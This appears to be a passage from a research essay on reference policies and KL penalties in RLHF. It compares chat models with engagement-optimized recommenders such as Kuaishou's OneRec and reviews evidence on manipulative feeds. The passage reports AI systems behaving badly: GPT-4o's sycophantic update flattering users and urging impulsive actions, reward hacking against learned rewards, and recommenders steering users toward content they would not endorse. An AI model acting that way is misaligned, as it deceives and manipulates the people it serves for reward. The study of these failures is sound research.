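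This dependence seems real but limited. People usually click on something before reading it, whereas a rater sees the whole answer. The penalty also applies to each prompt separately, so it depends on how the reference model would respond to that particular request. The model will draw heavily on clickbait to write a headline, but to fix a bug it will draw mostly on code and technical discussion, where clicks mattered much less. The objection is strongest for a companion chatbot that a company trains to prolong conversations, because then the reward is engagement too.

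### References that are earlier chat models

Building new models on old ones reduces independence more directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its fine-tuning data as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six domains, including mathematics and programming, and then used them to write training data for the final model. The final model was trained to imitate the specialists' output before it went through more reinforcement learning. It therefore started that stage as an imitation of policies already optimized for reward, much as a recommender does. He and colleagues also cite work that uses a preference-trained model directly as the reference.

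Such a reference carries its old reward forward, as an engagement-optimized recommender does. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that any language model can be read as the result of optimizing an implicit reward relative to some other model. Anchoring to an earlier chat model is therefore the same as anchoring to the pretrained model and adding the chat model's implicit reward to the new reward. If user ratings shaped the earlier model, they remain part of the objective even after the developer has written a better reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction with a similar weakness. It subtracts just enough reward from sycophantic answers to keep them from becoming more frequent than they are in the reference, so if the reference is an earlier chat model, the new model could be as sycophantic as the old one.

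The experiments by Wolf and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when a reference loses its independence. They ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preference labels and fitting a new reward model each time. In one version, every round restarted from the original supervised model. In another, each round started from the previous round's policy, which also became the reference. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies carried over between rounds overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth despite the new reward models. However, the KL penalty was tiny, and Wolf and colleagues partly blame a loss of variety from prolonged training, so the damage probably came more from starting at the previous policy than from penalizing divergence from it.

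The best-known case of user ratings going wrong in a chat model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the release, offline evaluations had looked good, and users in a small A/B test had liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

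This was a failure of the reward. OpenAI mentions neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, so we can't tell from the episode whether such a penalty failed to restrain the model or whether one would have helped. The episode also isn't evidence that sycophancy passed from one model to the next, since OpenAI says each update involves new post-training that starts from a pretrained model.

A chat model's feedback can resemble a recommender's when it is collected through thumbs ratings, because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward learned from these ratings favors sycophancy more than one learned from independent judges' ratings, because users with a misconception tend to prefer answers that repeat it. They have not tested the conjecture.

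OpenAI also describes running A/B tests before release to compare candidate models on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Choosing releases this way selects for user approval even if no rating enters the reward. If the chosen models then generate fine-tuning data for their successors, the selection carries over. It is much weaker than training on the ratings, since a choice among a few candidates conveys far less information than thousands of training steps, but it repeats with every release.

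### Training without a fixed reference

Many recent language models are trained without a conventional anchor. The RLHF Book's lecture reports that GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained with neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the developers set it to zero.

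Other developers have kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies its strength by domain and uses a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that removing the penalty caused "catastrophic failure". Without it, the software that generated outputs and the software that trained the model assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same text. The penalty had controlled this numerical problem, which has little to do with reward hacking.

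Developers have dropped the penalty mainly where a program can check the answer. In the mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty mattered when a model graded the answers but hardly at all when a rule did. This suggests dropping it is reasonable in those cases, because an independent reference adds little when the reward has few errors. Recent language-model practice is therefore a poor precedent for recommenders, since no program can check whether a video was good for the person who watched it. Shenfeld's results on reinforcement learning also indicate that the starting point still has an influence after the penalty is removed.

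A third approach keeps a penalty but moves the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term came to dominate the loss during training, and the policy almost stopped changing. To fix this, it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for such resets. They construct a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training with a fixed reference can still drive that answer's probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, and then take exponentially long to recover. Resets avoid this by allowing a strong penalty at every stage. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, anchors each update to whichever policy generated the data, which removes the need for a separate reference model.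 He and colleagues anchor to a geometric mixture of the original and current policies. On a helpfulness task, the resulting model beat the starting model in 88% of comparisons, compared with 81% for standard training.

After a reset, the reference is no longer independent of the reward, because optimizing that same reward helped produce it. The effects of successive rounds then multiply, as they do when a recommender retrains on its own logs.

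Yet resets often help. On a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets beat a fixed reference for three of four models, and for one of these the win rate against the dataset's reference summaries rose from 62% to 78%. A larger, independent reward model judged the summaries, so the gain was more than a better score on the proxy. On a second task, resets beat the fixed penalty for only one of three model sizes. These results count against the idea that a dependent reference is harmful in itself. Together with the failures that Wolf and colleagues saw, they suggest that the harm depends on whether the adopted policy has already learned to exploit errors in the reward. An objection to a recommender's reference policy therefore has to show that engagement optimization did damage, not only that it produced the policy.

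### How much of the contrast survives

Premise 2 holds for a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations and then trained against a reward model fitted afterwards, because its reference is independent of the proxy, though not necessarily safe. For reasoning models with checkable rewards, the premise is often false or irrelevant. Their starting points may imitate earlier optimized models, and many are trained with no penalty for moving away from the reference, but their rewards also leave less to exploit. The premise is weakest for chat models that learn from user ratings and from their predecessors' answers. These models differ from recommenders only in degree, and the difference shrinks with each generation trained on the previous one's answers.

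The remaining difference in kind is what a developer can go back to. If a chat model goes wrong, the pretrained model still exists, and it learned from a large amount of text that no chat model helped select. Fresh web text is a less secure fallback now that chat models write some of it, but the older collections remain. A recommender's log contains only items that some earlier system showed. If engagement shaped all of those systems, restarting from an older log leads back to an earlier engagement-optimized policy. The platform would then have to deliberately collect new data to get a reference that engagement did not select.

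## What the reference policy is in production recommenders

The argument's third premise is that a recommender's reference policy is a product of engagement optimization, because it imitates logs that earlier engagement-optimized systems produced. Checking this for a given system requires knowing which data the system imitates, which policy selected the items in those data, and what that policy optimized. Few companies publish all three. Kuaishou comes closest, and much of the public evidence concerns that one company, whose engineers described three versions of OneRec during 2025.

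### OneRec and the system it imitates

Before OneRec, Kuaishou picked videos with a cascade of models. The first stage retrieved candidates from the catalogue, the second discarded most of them, and the last ranked the rest. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, such cascades traditionally predict clicks, likes, comments and watch time separately, and engineers combine the predictions with hand-tuned weights. Kuaishou's old policy was therefore optimized for engagement, but it also served hundreds of other goals from users, creators and the platform, which engineers had built into the cascade's various stages.

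OneRec replaced the cascade with one generative model. In pretraining, the model first learned to imitate the cascade's feed by minimizing the forward KL divergence from the feed to the model. A model with 0.9 billion parameters converged after about 100 billion examples, which is less than a week's worth because Kuaishou's pipeline processes about 18 billion a day.

After pretraining, two kinds of training run side by side on live data. One continues the imitation on recent sessions, after engineers drop the 50% with the shortest play duration. The other is reinforcement learning on a random 1% of the users in those data. For each user, the model generates 512 items, a reward model scores them, and training makes the items that score above the group's average more probable. The score, called the P-Score, comes from a neural network whose preference labels all record user behavior. The network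 has a separate component for each kind of engagement and a final component that combines their outputs into one personalized score.

The engineers removed the usual KL penalty because the imitation loss already kept the model stable. In effect, they replaced a reverse KL penalty toward a fixed model with a forward KL penalty toward a recent, filtered feed. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the next version, gives the imitation stage two purposes: tracking users' changing interests and stopping the model from moving too far from the pretrained one.

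This anchor has been selected for engagement twice. First the old system picked the videos, and then the engineers filtered the sessions to keep the ones people watched longest. If 30% of sessions are manipulative, and 60% of those survive the filter compared with 46% of the others, the manipulative share of the imitation data is 36%. The model therefore imitates a somewhat more manipulative feed than the one users saw, even before any reinforcement learning.

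Kuaishou's engineers added reinforcement learning to get past the old system's performance "ceiling", but OneRec's first large test suggests that the new model began very close to the old system on the metrics Kuaishou cares about most. Over one week, with 5% of traffic, the generator alone changed the time users spent in the main app by 0.01% and watch time by 0.07%. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in app time as statistically significant, so the two systems were about even. Likes fell by 2% and follows by 2.9%. App time rose clearly, by 0.54%, only when the engineers added a step in which the reward model chose among the generated videos. A good imitation of the old system would be expected to perform about the same, but two feeds can also hold people for equally long with different videos.

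Kuaishou's engineers found that, unless they filtered its output, OneRec showed considerably more material from content farms, which repost and clip other people's videos, than the old system did. An imitation loss might allow this because forward KL only lightly penalizes additions to what the old system showed, but the old system's own filters could also explain part of the difference. The technical report does not isolate the cause.

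To correct this, the engineers changed the reward. Whenever the share of viral content exceeded a target, they multiplied that content's P-Score by a factor between 0 and 1. Exposure to viral content fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app time held steady. This is good evidence that an anchored recommender can move away from content its operators dislike with little loss of engagement. But the method requires a label for the content and a target for its share, and manipulative videos are much harder to label than reposted ones.

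### Reward-weighted imitation

Some developers avoid reinforcement learning and change how much each logged example counts. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, test this on public data and on data from Netflix. They train the recommender to imitate its log, but multiply each example's loss by the exponential of its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{log}}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

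Here $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. The derivation first maximizes reward subject to a limit on the reverse KL to the logging policy, which gives the familiar target, the logging policy reweighted by $e^{r/\lambda}$. It then fits the model to that target by minimizing the forward KL from the target to the model. The reference is therefore the logging policy, and the reverse KL constraint determines which of its behaviors the target keeps. The forward KL affects the result only when the model cannot represent the target exactly.

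Like plain imitation, the method doesn't require the logging policy's probabilities. It also needs no reward model, since it uses only rewards observed from users. Chidambaram and colleagues say it therefore cannot hack its reward. It can't exploit errors in a learned reward model, but it gives no protection if the observed reward is a poor measure of benefit.

One of their complaints about ordinary imitation is that it copies accidental clicks and clickbait as faithfully as choices people were happy with. Weighting helps if the reward is higher for the choices people were happy with. The public datasets use star ratings, which people give after watching a film or reading a book, so clickbait would probably score badly. If the reward were watch time, the same formula could give more weight to an absorbing video that people later regretted watching.

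The weights leave much of the logging policy in place. On the public datasets, recommendations were best with $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 1. Suppose one kind of user rates one film five stars and another two, and the old system led them to the two-star film a hundred times as often. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward raises the better film's relative odds by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, so the new policy still recommends the worse film five times as often. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor is about 400, so the new policy recommends the better film four times as often.

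In these experiments, methods that moved further from the log did badly. On a dataset of a million film ratings, plain imitation scored 0.130 on a standard ranking measure from 0 to 1, and reward-weighted imitation scored 0.147. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning against a learned reward model scored only 0.030, even though the reward model rated that policy's recommendations highest on average. The reward model was not much use, since on most datasets it predicted ratings no better than an item's average rating did.

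These results support anchoring as a defense against a bad reward model, but the test relied on logged choices and ratings. A method succeeded when it gave a high rank to an item that the user had chosen and then rated at least 4.5 stars. A film that the old system had ranked low could rarely count as a success, however good it was, because few users had had the chance to choose it.

Liang and Vlassis, who use the same weighting, measured how far it moves a policy from the estimated logging policy. They used Netflix ratings from about 473,000 users and measured distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69. The distance was 0.08 with $\beta$ at 1,000, 0.12 with $\beta$ at 0.1, and 0.22 with $\beta$ at 0.001. Importance sampling, a common alternative that reweights logged outcomes by how much more likely the new policy is than the logging policy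 to show each item, produced a policy 0.50 away. Liang and Vlassis present control over this distance as an advantage, assuming that a commercial system's previous policy is "of decent quality". They mean quality as measured by reward, which is not enough to make the policy a safe reference.

### Constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from a fixed log, with no new trials on users, needs such a constraint even more, because it also overestimates an item's long-run value. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* compares five ways of keeping the new policy close to the logging policy, using click and purchase data from two online shops.

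Two of the five methods are the familiar KL constraints. The forward version adds an imitation loss. The reverse version again becomes reward-weighted imitation, but it weights each item by its estimated long-run value instead of its immediate reward. A third method discourages items whose probability under the logging policy falls below a threshold. The fourth applies the reverse KL to estimates of future value as well as to the current choice, so it also discourages choices that lead to later departures from the logging policy.

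The fifth is the clearest example of an old policy entering a new objective. It adds a multiple of the logging policy's log-probability to the reward, giving $r + \alpha \log \hat\pi_b$, where $\hat\pi_b$ is the estimated logging policy. If the old system chose one item a hundred times as often as another, the first item's bonus is $4.6\alpha$ higher than the second's, regardless of what users thought of either.

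On one shop's data, a method with no constraint placed the user's next item in its top five 23.4% of the time, compared with 28.8% for plain imitation. Imitation combined with reinforcement learning reached 32.0%, the reverse KL constraint 30.8%, and the fourth method 32.7%. The constraints made this kind of reinforcement learning usable. But the experiments used public datasets and no live traffic, and an unknown mixture of earlier policies produced the logs. The results show why a developer would anchor to a log, but they can't confirm that engagement optimization produced that log.

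### Clipping against a recent copy

Some methods limit each training step instead of the total distance from an old policy. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, describe the usual arrangement. The reference is a slightly older copy of the model, which also generates the candidate items. For each code, training compares the new probability with the copy's:

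$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{code})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{code})}.$$

Training raises the probability of an item's codes if the item did well and lowers it if the item did badly. Clipping removes the incentive to go further once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$ in the first case or drops below $1-\epsilon$ in the second. It limits the ratio for items that the copy generated, rather than adding a KL penalty in either direction.

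Clipping doesn't limit how far the model can drift in the long run, because the copy it is compared against keeps being replaced. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a probability could rise by about a fifth before each replacement, enough to take it from 1% to 38% in twenty replacements. If a recommender has a clip but no imitation loss, its old feed influences it mainly as a starting point. OneRec has both, so its lasting constraint comes from the logged data that the imitation loss trains it to reproduce.

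Kuaishou's engineers ran OneRec's reinforcement learning with two different references for generating candidates: the pretrained model, which stays fixed, and the current policy, which moves as training proceeds. The reward was a single predicted measure of viewing. The moving reference raised it from 0.226 to 0.239, a gain of 5.6%, but increased app time by only 0.05 percentage points more than the fixed reference did, which is below Kuaishou's threshold for significance. The engineers attribute this gap to slight reward hacking. In both versions, users watched about 13% to 14% fewer videos than under the old system but spent more time on them. The fixed reference, which imitates the old feed, thus prevented a small amount of reward hacking, much as a reference should, even though that feed came from engagement optimization.

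OneRec-V2 replaces the usual clipping with gradient-bounded policy optimization, a method that Zheng and colleagues develop further. The model learns from items that the old cascade showed, and the cascade is too complex to recover the probability with which it chose them. The engineers use the model's own current probability instead, so the ratio that clipping would limit is always one and clipping has no effect. Training then became unstable because of disliked items that already had a low probability under the model. Gradient-bounded policy optimization weakens the push against a disliked item as the item's probability approaches zero.

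This design has a side effect on how the old feed changes. If an item is a single code and the model gives it a probability of 1%, an unusually long watch pushes its raw score up with a strength of 0.99, while a "dislike" pushes it down with a strength of only 0.01. At a probability of 50%, both strengths are 0.5. Dislikes can therefore make an item less likely to be recommended if the model recommends it constantly, but they hardly affect items it recommends rarely. The design is sensible for stability, but it leaves some unwanted content in the feed, much as a KL penalty does.

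### Anchoring while the recommender runs

A platform can also leave the generator alone and apply the reward when it produces recommendations. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* presents a system of this kind that Kuaishou has deployed. A small scoring network reads the frozen generator's internal state and estimates the business value of each possible next code. The system then ranks the codes by

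$$\log P(\text{code}) + \frac{R(\text{code})}{\beta},$$

where $P$ is the generator's probability and $R$ is the estimated value. This is the logarithm of the exponential formula without its constant. The reference is the frozen generator and the constraint is reverse KL, applied to one code at a time.

The paper says most generative recommenders merely fit the exposure distribution of existing online systems. If the generator is one of these, regularizing toward it explicitly keeps the new policy close to what an older system showed users. The values the paper adds include clicks and the virtual gifts viewers buy for performers.

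A platform could lower the value of a harmful item as soon as somebody identified it, because nothing has to be retrained. Bringing back what the old feed lacked is harder, because a code with a probability of 0.1% needs an advantage of $4.6\beta$ to match one at 10%. The search also builds items from left to right and keeps only the best partial results, so it can drop an item with an unlikely first code before considering its later codes. Applying the reward at every step reduces this problem, compared with reranking finished items, but only if the scoring network detects an item's value before the search drops it.

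### What users chose and what they were shown

All these methods except clipping take their reference from a log. One could object to calling that reference the old recommender's policy, because although OneRec's pretraining fits items that the old system showed, many recommenders learn to predict what users clicked, bought or rated. A model of people's choices seems closer to a language model's imitation of human writing than to a copy of the old recommender.

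The objection is half right. A logged choice requires two events: the system shows the item, and the user responds. If $e(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the old system shows item $y$ to a user with history $x$, and $c(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the user responds when it does, the imitated distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e(y \mid x)\; c(y \mid x).$$

The reference policy reflects both what the system shows and how users respond. The responses bring in human judgment, which can improve the reference. Suppose manipulative items make up 30% of what the system shows. If users respond to them half as often as to other items, their share of the logged choices is 18%. If users respond twice as often, the share is 46%. The result depends on what counts as a response. For example, people may click on misleading headlines more often than on honest ones, yet rate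 the articles lower.

An engagement-optimized system shows an item more when it expects a response, so $e$ already reflects an estimate of $c$. Multiplying the two counts users' responsiveness twice, and adding a reward based on engagement counts it a third time. In the 46% example, a further reward advantage of $1\lambda$ for manipulative items under reward-weighted imitation would raise their share to 70%.

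How much the old system contributes depends on the service. People who rate films may have heard of them from friends, reviews or a search, and the recommender has little influence on such choices. In a short-video feed, the next video starts automatically, and the user mainly decides whether to keep watching. Liang and Vlassis estimate their logging policy by fitting the films that people rated, so their estimated policy is this mixture of exposure and choice, with an unknown amount of outside influence.

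Even genuine choices can mislead a model trained on them. In *OneSearch-V2*, a paper on Kuaishou's shopping search, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer with a flower allergy who searches for seasonal fresh flowers. The system should avoid the varieties that would make this customer ill, even if other people who typed the same words usually bought them. A model fitted to the log tends to recommend the popular varieties anyway. According to the paper, the earlier version of the search system overfitted "narrow historical preferences" and reinforced an existing bias against rarely sold items. Its reward model came from the same behavior logs and had the same problem.

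Of the Kuaishou papers, this one comes closest to the complaint in premise 3, although the defect is narrowness, not manipulation. The premise is well supported for Kuaishou's own systems, because the generator imitates a feed that an engagement-tuned cascade selected, and the reward also comes from engagement. For the methods tested on public ratings and purchases, the reference reflects both what an unknown recommender showed people and how they responded. The premise may hold for those data too, but nobody has documented the policies behind them well enough to tell.

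### How a renewed reference accumulates

An engagement-optimized reference matters more if each release becomes the reference for the next. The first OneRec paper (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a series of models, $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on. The current model generates 128 possible sessions for a user, and a reward model picks the best and the worst based on predicted watch time, views, follows and likes. The next model starts as a copy of the current one and learns to prefer the better session.

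The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which obtains the KL-penalized policy from pairs of outputs without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. Its loss compares how much the new model has raised the better session and the worse one, relative to a reference:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{M_{t+1}(\text{better})}{M_t(\text{better})} - \beta \log\frac{M_{t+1}(\text{worse})}{M_t(\text{worse})}\right),$$

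where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The reference is the previous model, $M_t$, and the constraint that the method stands for is reverse KL. When a round finishes, the new model takes over as the reference.

Deng and colleagues also keep an imitation loss on sessions they select for quality. A session qualifies if the user watched at least five videos, stayed beyond a set time, or liked, saved or shared something. These logged sessions are therefore a second anchor, which also changes once the new model starts serving users. In a live test on 1% of traffic, the largest model trained this way raised total watch time by 1.68% over the old cascade.

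When each release uses the previous one as its reference, the changes in the odds multiply. In the earlier example, where manipulative items had a reward advantage of $D = 0.2\beta$ in each round, their share rises from 5% to about 6% after one round, 28% after ten, and 74% after twenty. An imitation loss of the same strength has almost the same effect in the first round, raising the share to 6.2%. No single release adds more than about five percentage points, so a team that compares each model only with the previous one may never see an alarming change, whereas comparing it with the first model would reveal the total increase.

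This is the worst case for a given advantage, because it assumes the new reference contains only the last release's output. Real logs can be mixed. When OneRec served about a quarter of Kuaishou's main traffic, the old cascade still produced most of the data. The next table keeps $D/\beta$ at 0.2 and starts from a manipulative share of 5%, but assumes part of each new log comes from a source whose share stays at 5%.

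| Part of the log from the last release | Share after 10 releases | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 19% | 55% |
| 100% | 28% | approaches 100% |

Outside data almost stops the accumulation if it steadily makes up at least half of the log, and even a tenth slows it considerably. But the outside source has to be independent, and Kuaishou's old cascade wasn't, because it served much the same engagement goals. The first row therefore makes the situation in 2025 look better than it was. The cascade's role was also shrinking. OneRec had already taken over all traffic in the company's local-services business, and the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* refers to its full deployment.

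Platforms have a good commercial reason to let this happen. Kuaishou's engineers compared reinforcement learning for OneRec using only the old cascade's samples with a version that also used OneRec's own. With the cascade's samples alone, comments in the main app fell by 5.0% and video views by 0.9%. With OneRec's samples included, comments rose by 6.4% and views by 0.7%, while app time rose slightly more. The engineers call this self-improvement through user feedback. Including OneRec's own samples gave better results on every measure except watch time, but it also lets small biases compound.

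### Whether the reward stays the same

The figures for ten and twenty releases assume that manipulative items keep the same advantage throughout. That assumption is open to doubt because Kuaishou changed OneRec's reward twice in about six months. The first version had a reward model for whole sessions. The next used the P-Score, with its reduction for viral content. OneRec-V2 introduced rewards taken directly from user behavior, comparing how long a user watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of videos in a batch by this measure score $+1$, disliked videos score $-1$, and the rest score zero.

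Changes like these can alter the advantage of a particular kind of content without much effect on the main metrics. In a test of OneRec-V2 in the main app, the reward model raised app time by 0.27% and direct feedback raised it by 0.30%. But the reward model raised comments by 15.5% and likes by 6.6%, while direct feedback raised them by only 0.9% and 2.4%. A manipulative video that works by provoking arguments in the comments probably had a much larger advantage with the reward model than with direct feedback. This is a guess, because the company did not classify the videos.

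If the advantage changed sign at random from one release to the next, most of the accumulation would cancel. If $D/\beta$ averaged zero and typically varied by 0.2 in either direction, a share that began at 5% would usually end between about 3% and 9% after ten releases, instead of at 28%. The large figures therefore require an advantage that persists across releases.

A reward's effect can also change as the feed changes, even if nobody edits the code. In an extreme case under OneRec-V2's rule, every user always watches manipulative videos for longer than comparable ones, and nobody presses "dislike". When manipulative videos are 5% of the feed, all of them count as $+1$, along with about 21% of the other videos. At 25%, all of them still count and none of the others do. At 80%, only 31% of the manipulative videos count, because they now mostly compete with each other. The difference in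 average reward between manipulative videos and the others rises from 0.79 to 1 and then falls to 0.31, so the growth in manipulative videos slows only after they fill most of the feed.

Users and creators would change the advantage too. Users may tire of a trick or learn to recognize it, which lowers its reward, while creators who earn their income from views have a strong incentive to find a replacement. The overall share of tricks could then stay level even as the tricks themselves change. A new trick starts with a low probability under the reference policy, so a reverse KL penalty would slow its spread more than an imitation loss would.

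Kuaishou's three rewards all depend on viewing time. The first reward model predicts it, the P-Score includes it, and OneRec-V2 relies on it almost entirely, because dislikes are its only other signal. Kuaishou's engineers chose viewing time because it tracks the company's most important metrics, time in the app and how often people return over a week. Content that keeps people watching when they would rather have stopped is the kind most likely to accumulate, because it has had an advantage under all three rewards, whereas content that gains comments or likes by manipulation may lose its advantage when the reward is next revised.

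## Whether engagement optimization has made existing policies manipulative

The examples so far used invented manipulative shares, such as 5% and 30%. Premise 4 is that real feeds also have such a share, because engagement optimization left manipulative tendencies in the systems that produced the logs. Testing this claim requires a definition of manipulation that lets evidence count for or against it. Several large field experiments provide relevant evidence, though most of the researchers were studying politics.

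### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers still dispute what manipulation is, even between people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four ideas in existing definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if it behaves as if it were planning toward some objective, which distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident without implying that the system has a mind. Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

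None of these ideas is enough to define manipulation by itself. A recommender can have an incentive that it never acts on, perhaps because it had too little training data. Researchers disagree about how to measure intent in a trained network. Identifying harm requires judging which changes in a person are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgment by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this would include software that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn more.

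A manipulative tendency, as defined at the outset, is a disposition to gain engagement by influencing users in ways they would not endorse. For this to be present, three things must be true:

- The policy changes what users do, feel, believe or want.
- It gains engagement through that change, and training reinforced the behavior for this reason.
- Users would reject the change if they understood it.

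The second condition covers incentive and a weak form of intent. The policy doesn't have to plan anything, but if the influence stopped producing engagement, further training should make the behavior fade. The third condition uses the user's own judgment instead of a general theory of harm. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, or whether they approve of a change after it has happened. But platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers, and people may approve of a change only because it has already altered their standards.

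Persuasion differs from manipulation because the person knows about the attempt and accepts it. On Carroll and colleagues' account, someone who knows about the influence but does not accept it is being coerced, which makes covertness close to essential to manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness only as a useful proxy and warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. Asking whether people endorse the influence avoids part of this problem, since influence can be visible and still unwelcome.

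Giving people what they want also raises engagement. If a keen cook watches more because the app has found better cooking videos, the cook would endorse the extra viewing. Harmful content is a separate matter, because it can reach people without any policy steering them toward it. A chronological feed will show a health hoax if a friend posts one. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studies found that many viewers reached politically extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, after critics had often suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

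### Outrage and autoplay

If outrage clips fill 40% of someone's feed, whether the policy is manipulative depends on why the clips are there and whether the user wants them. The user may follow accounts that post little else, so a chronological feed would look much the same. In that case the ranking has not steered them, although the feed may still be bad for them. Or the ranking may promote the clips because the user comments on them. If the user says they opened the app to argue about politics, the feed is giving them what they want. But if they comment because the clips make them angry, and they would prefer a calmer feed, the policy is manipulative.

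The log could look identical in all three cases because it records the clip and the comment but not whether the user would have approved of the process connecting them. For the same reason, a platform cannot simply count the manipulative items in its old data.

Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommenders have learned to exploit anger and sensational wording. They note that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that the ranking had been favoring them. They acknowledge that supply and demand, or the way posts spread through networks, could explain part of the pattern.

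*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes a trial with 76 regular Netflix viewers in the US. Half turned autoplay off, so the next episode no longer started by itself after five seconds. Over 10 to 17 days, they watched 21 minutes less per day than the other half, after adjustment for each group's earlier viewing, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Participants averaged about 50 minutes of viewing a day before the trial, but both groups watched more during it, probably because they knew researchers were interested in their viewing.

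Autoplay therefore influences people and raises engagement, but it is less clear whether they endorse it. Before the trial, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked content to continue automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, they were divided about whether its convenience outweighed its effects, but nobody had told them about the 21 minutes. Autoplay saves some effort for a viewer who meant to watch three episodes, but it meets the definition of manipulation for a viewer who meant to watch only one and would switch it off on learning what it did.

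Netflix's designers wrote the autoplay countdown, and it works the same way for everyone, so it isn't evidence about a learned policy. Keeping a new recommender close to an old one would not preserve the countdown, but it could preserve a tendency to recommend whatever is hardest to stop watching. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long series they continue only because of the time they have already spent on it. A short-video feed combines autoplay with a learned policy, which chooses each video that starts automatically.

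### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that engagement ranking influences people comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran it without the company's involvement and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X offered an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers paid US users to keep to one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% reported that they had mostly or always complied.

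Some participants had to change feeds and some did not, so the design contains two experiments. One measures the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which are based on how much people differ from one another.

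| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

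Except in the last row, every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant at the 5% level, and no effect of switching it off is. An effect of 0.12 is small for an individual. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person from the group that switched to the algorithm would hold more conservative views than a random person from the group that did not about 53% of the time, instead of 50%. The differences are easier to see on particular questions. For example, 25% of people with the algorithm thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of people without it.

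In browser data from several hundred participants, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organizations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. Political activists and entertainment accounts also had larger shares of the algorithmic feed.

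People also followed some of the accounts that the algorithm showed them. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Because of these follows, after seven weeks of the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who never switched. This helps explain why turning the algorithm off changed so little, since users kept following the accounts it had led them to.

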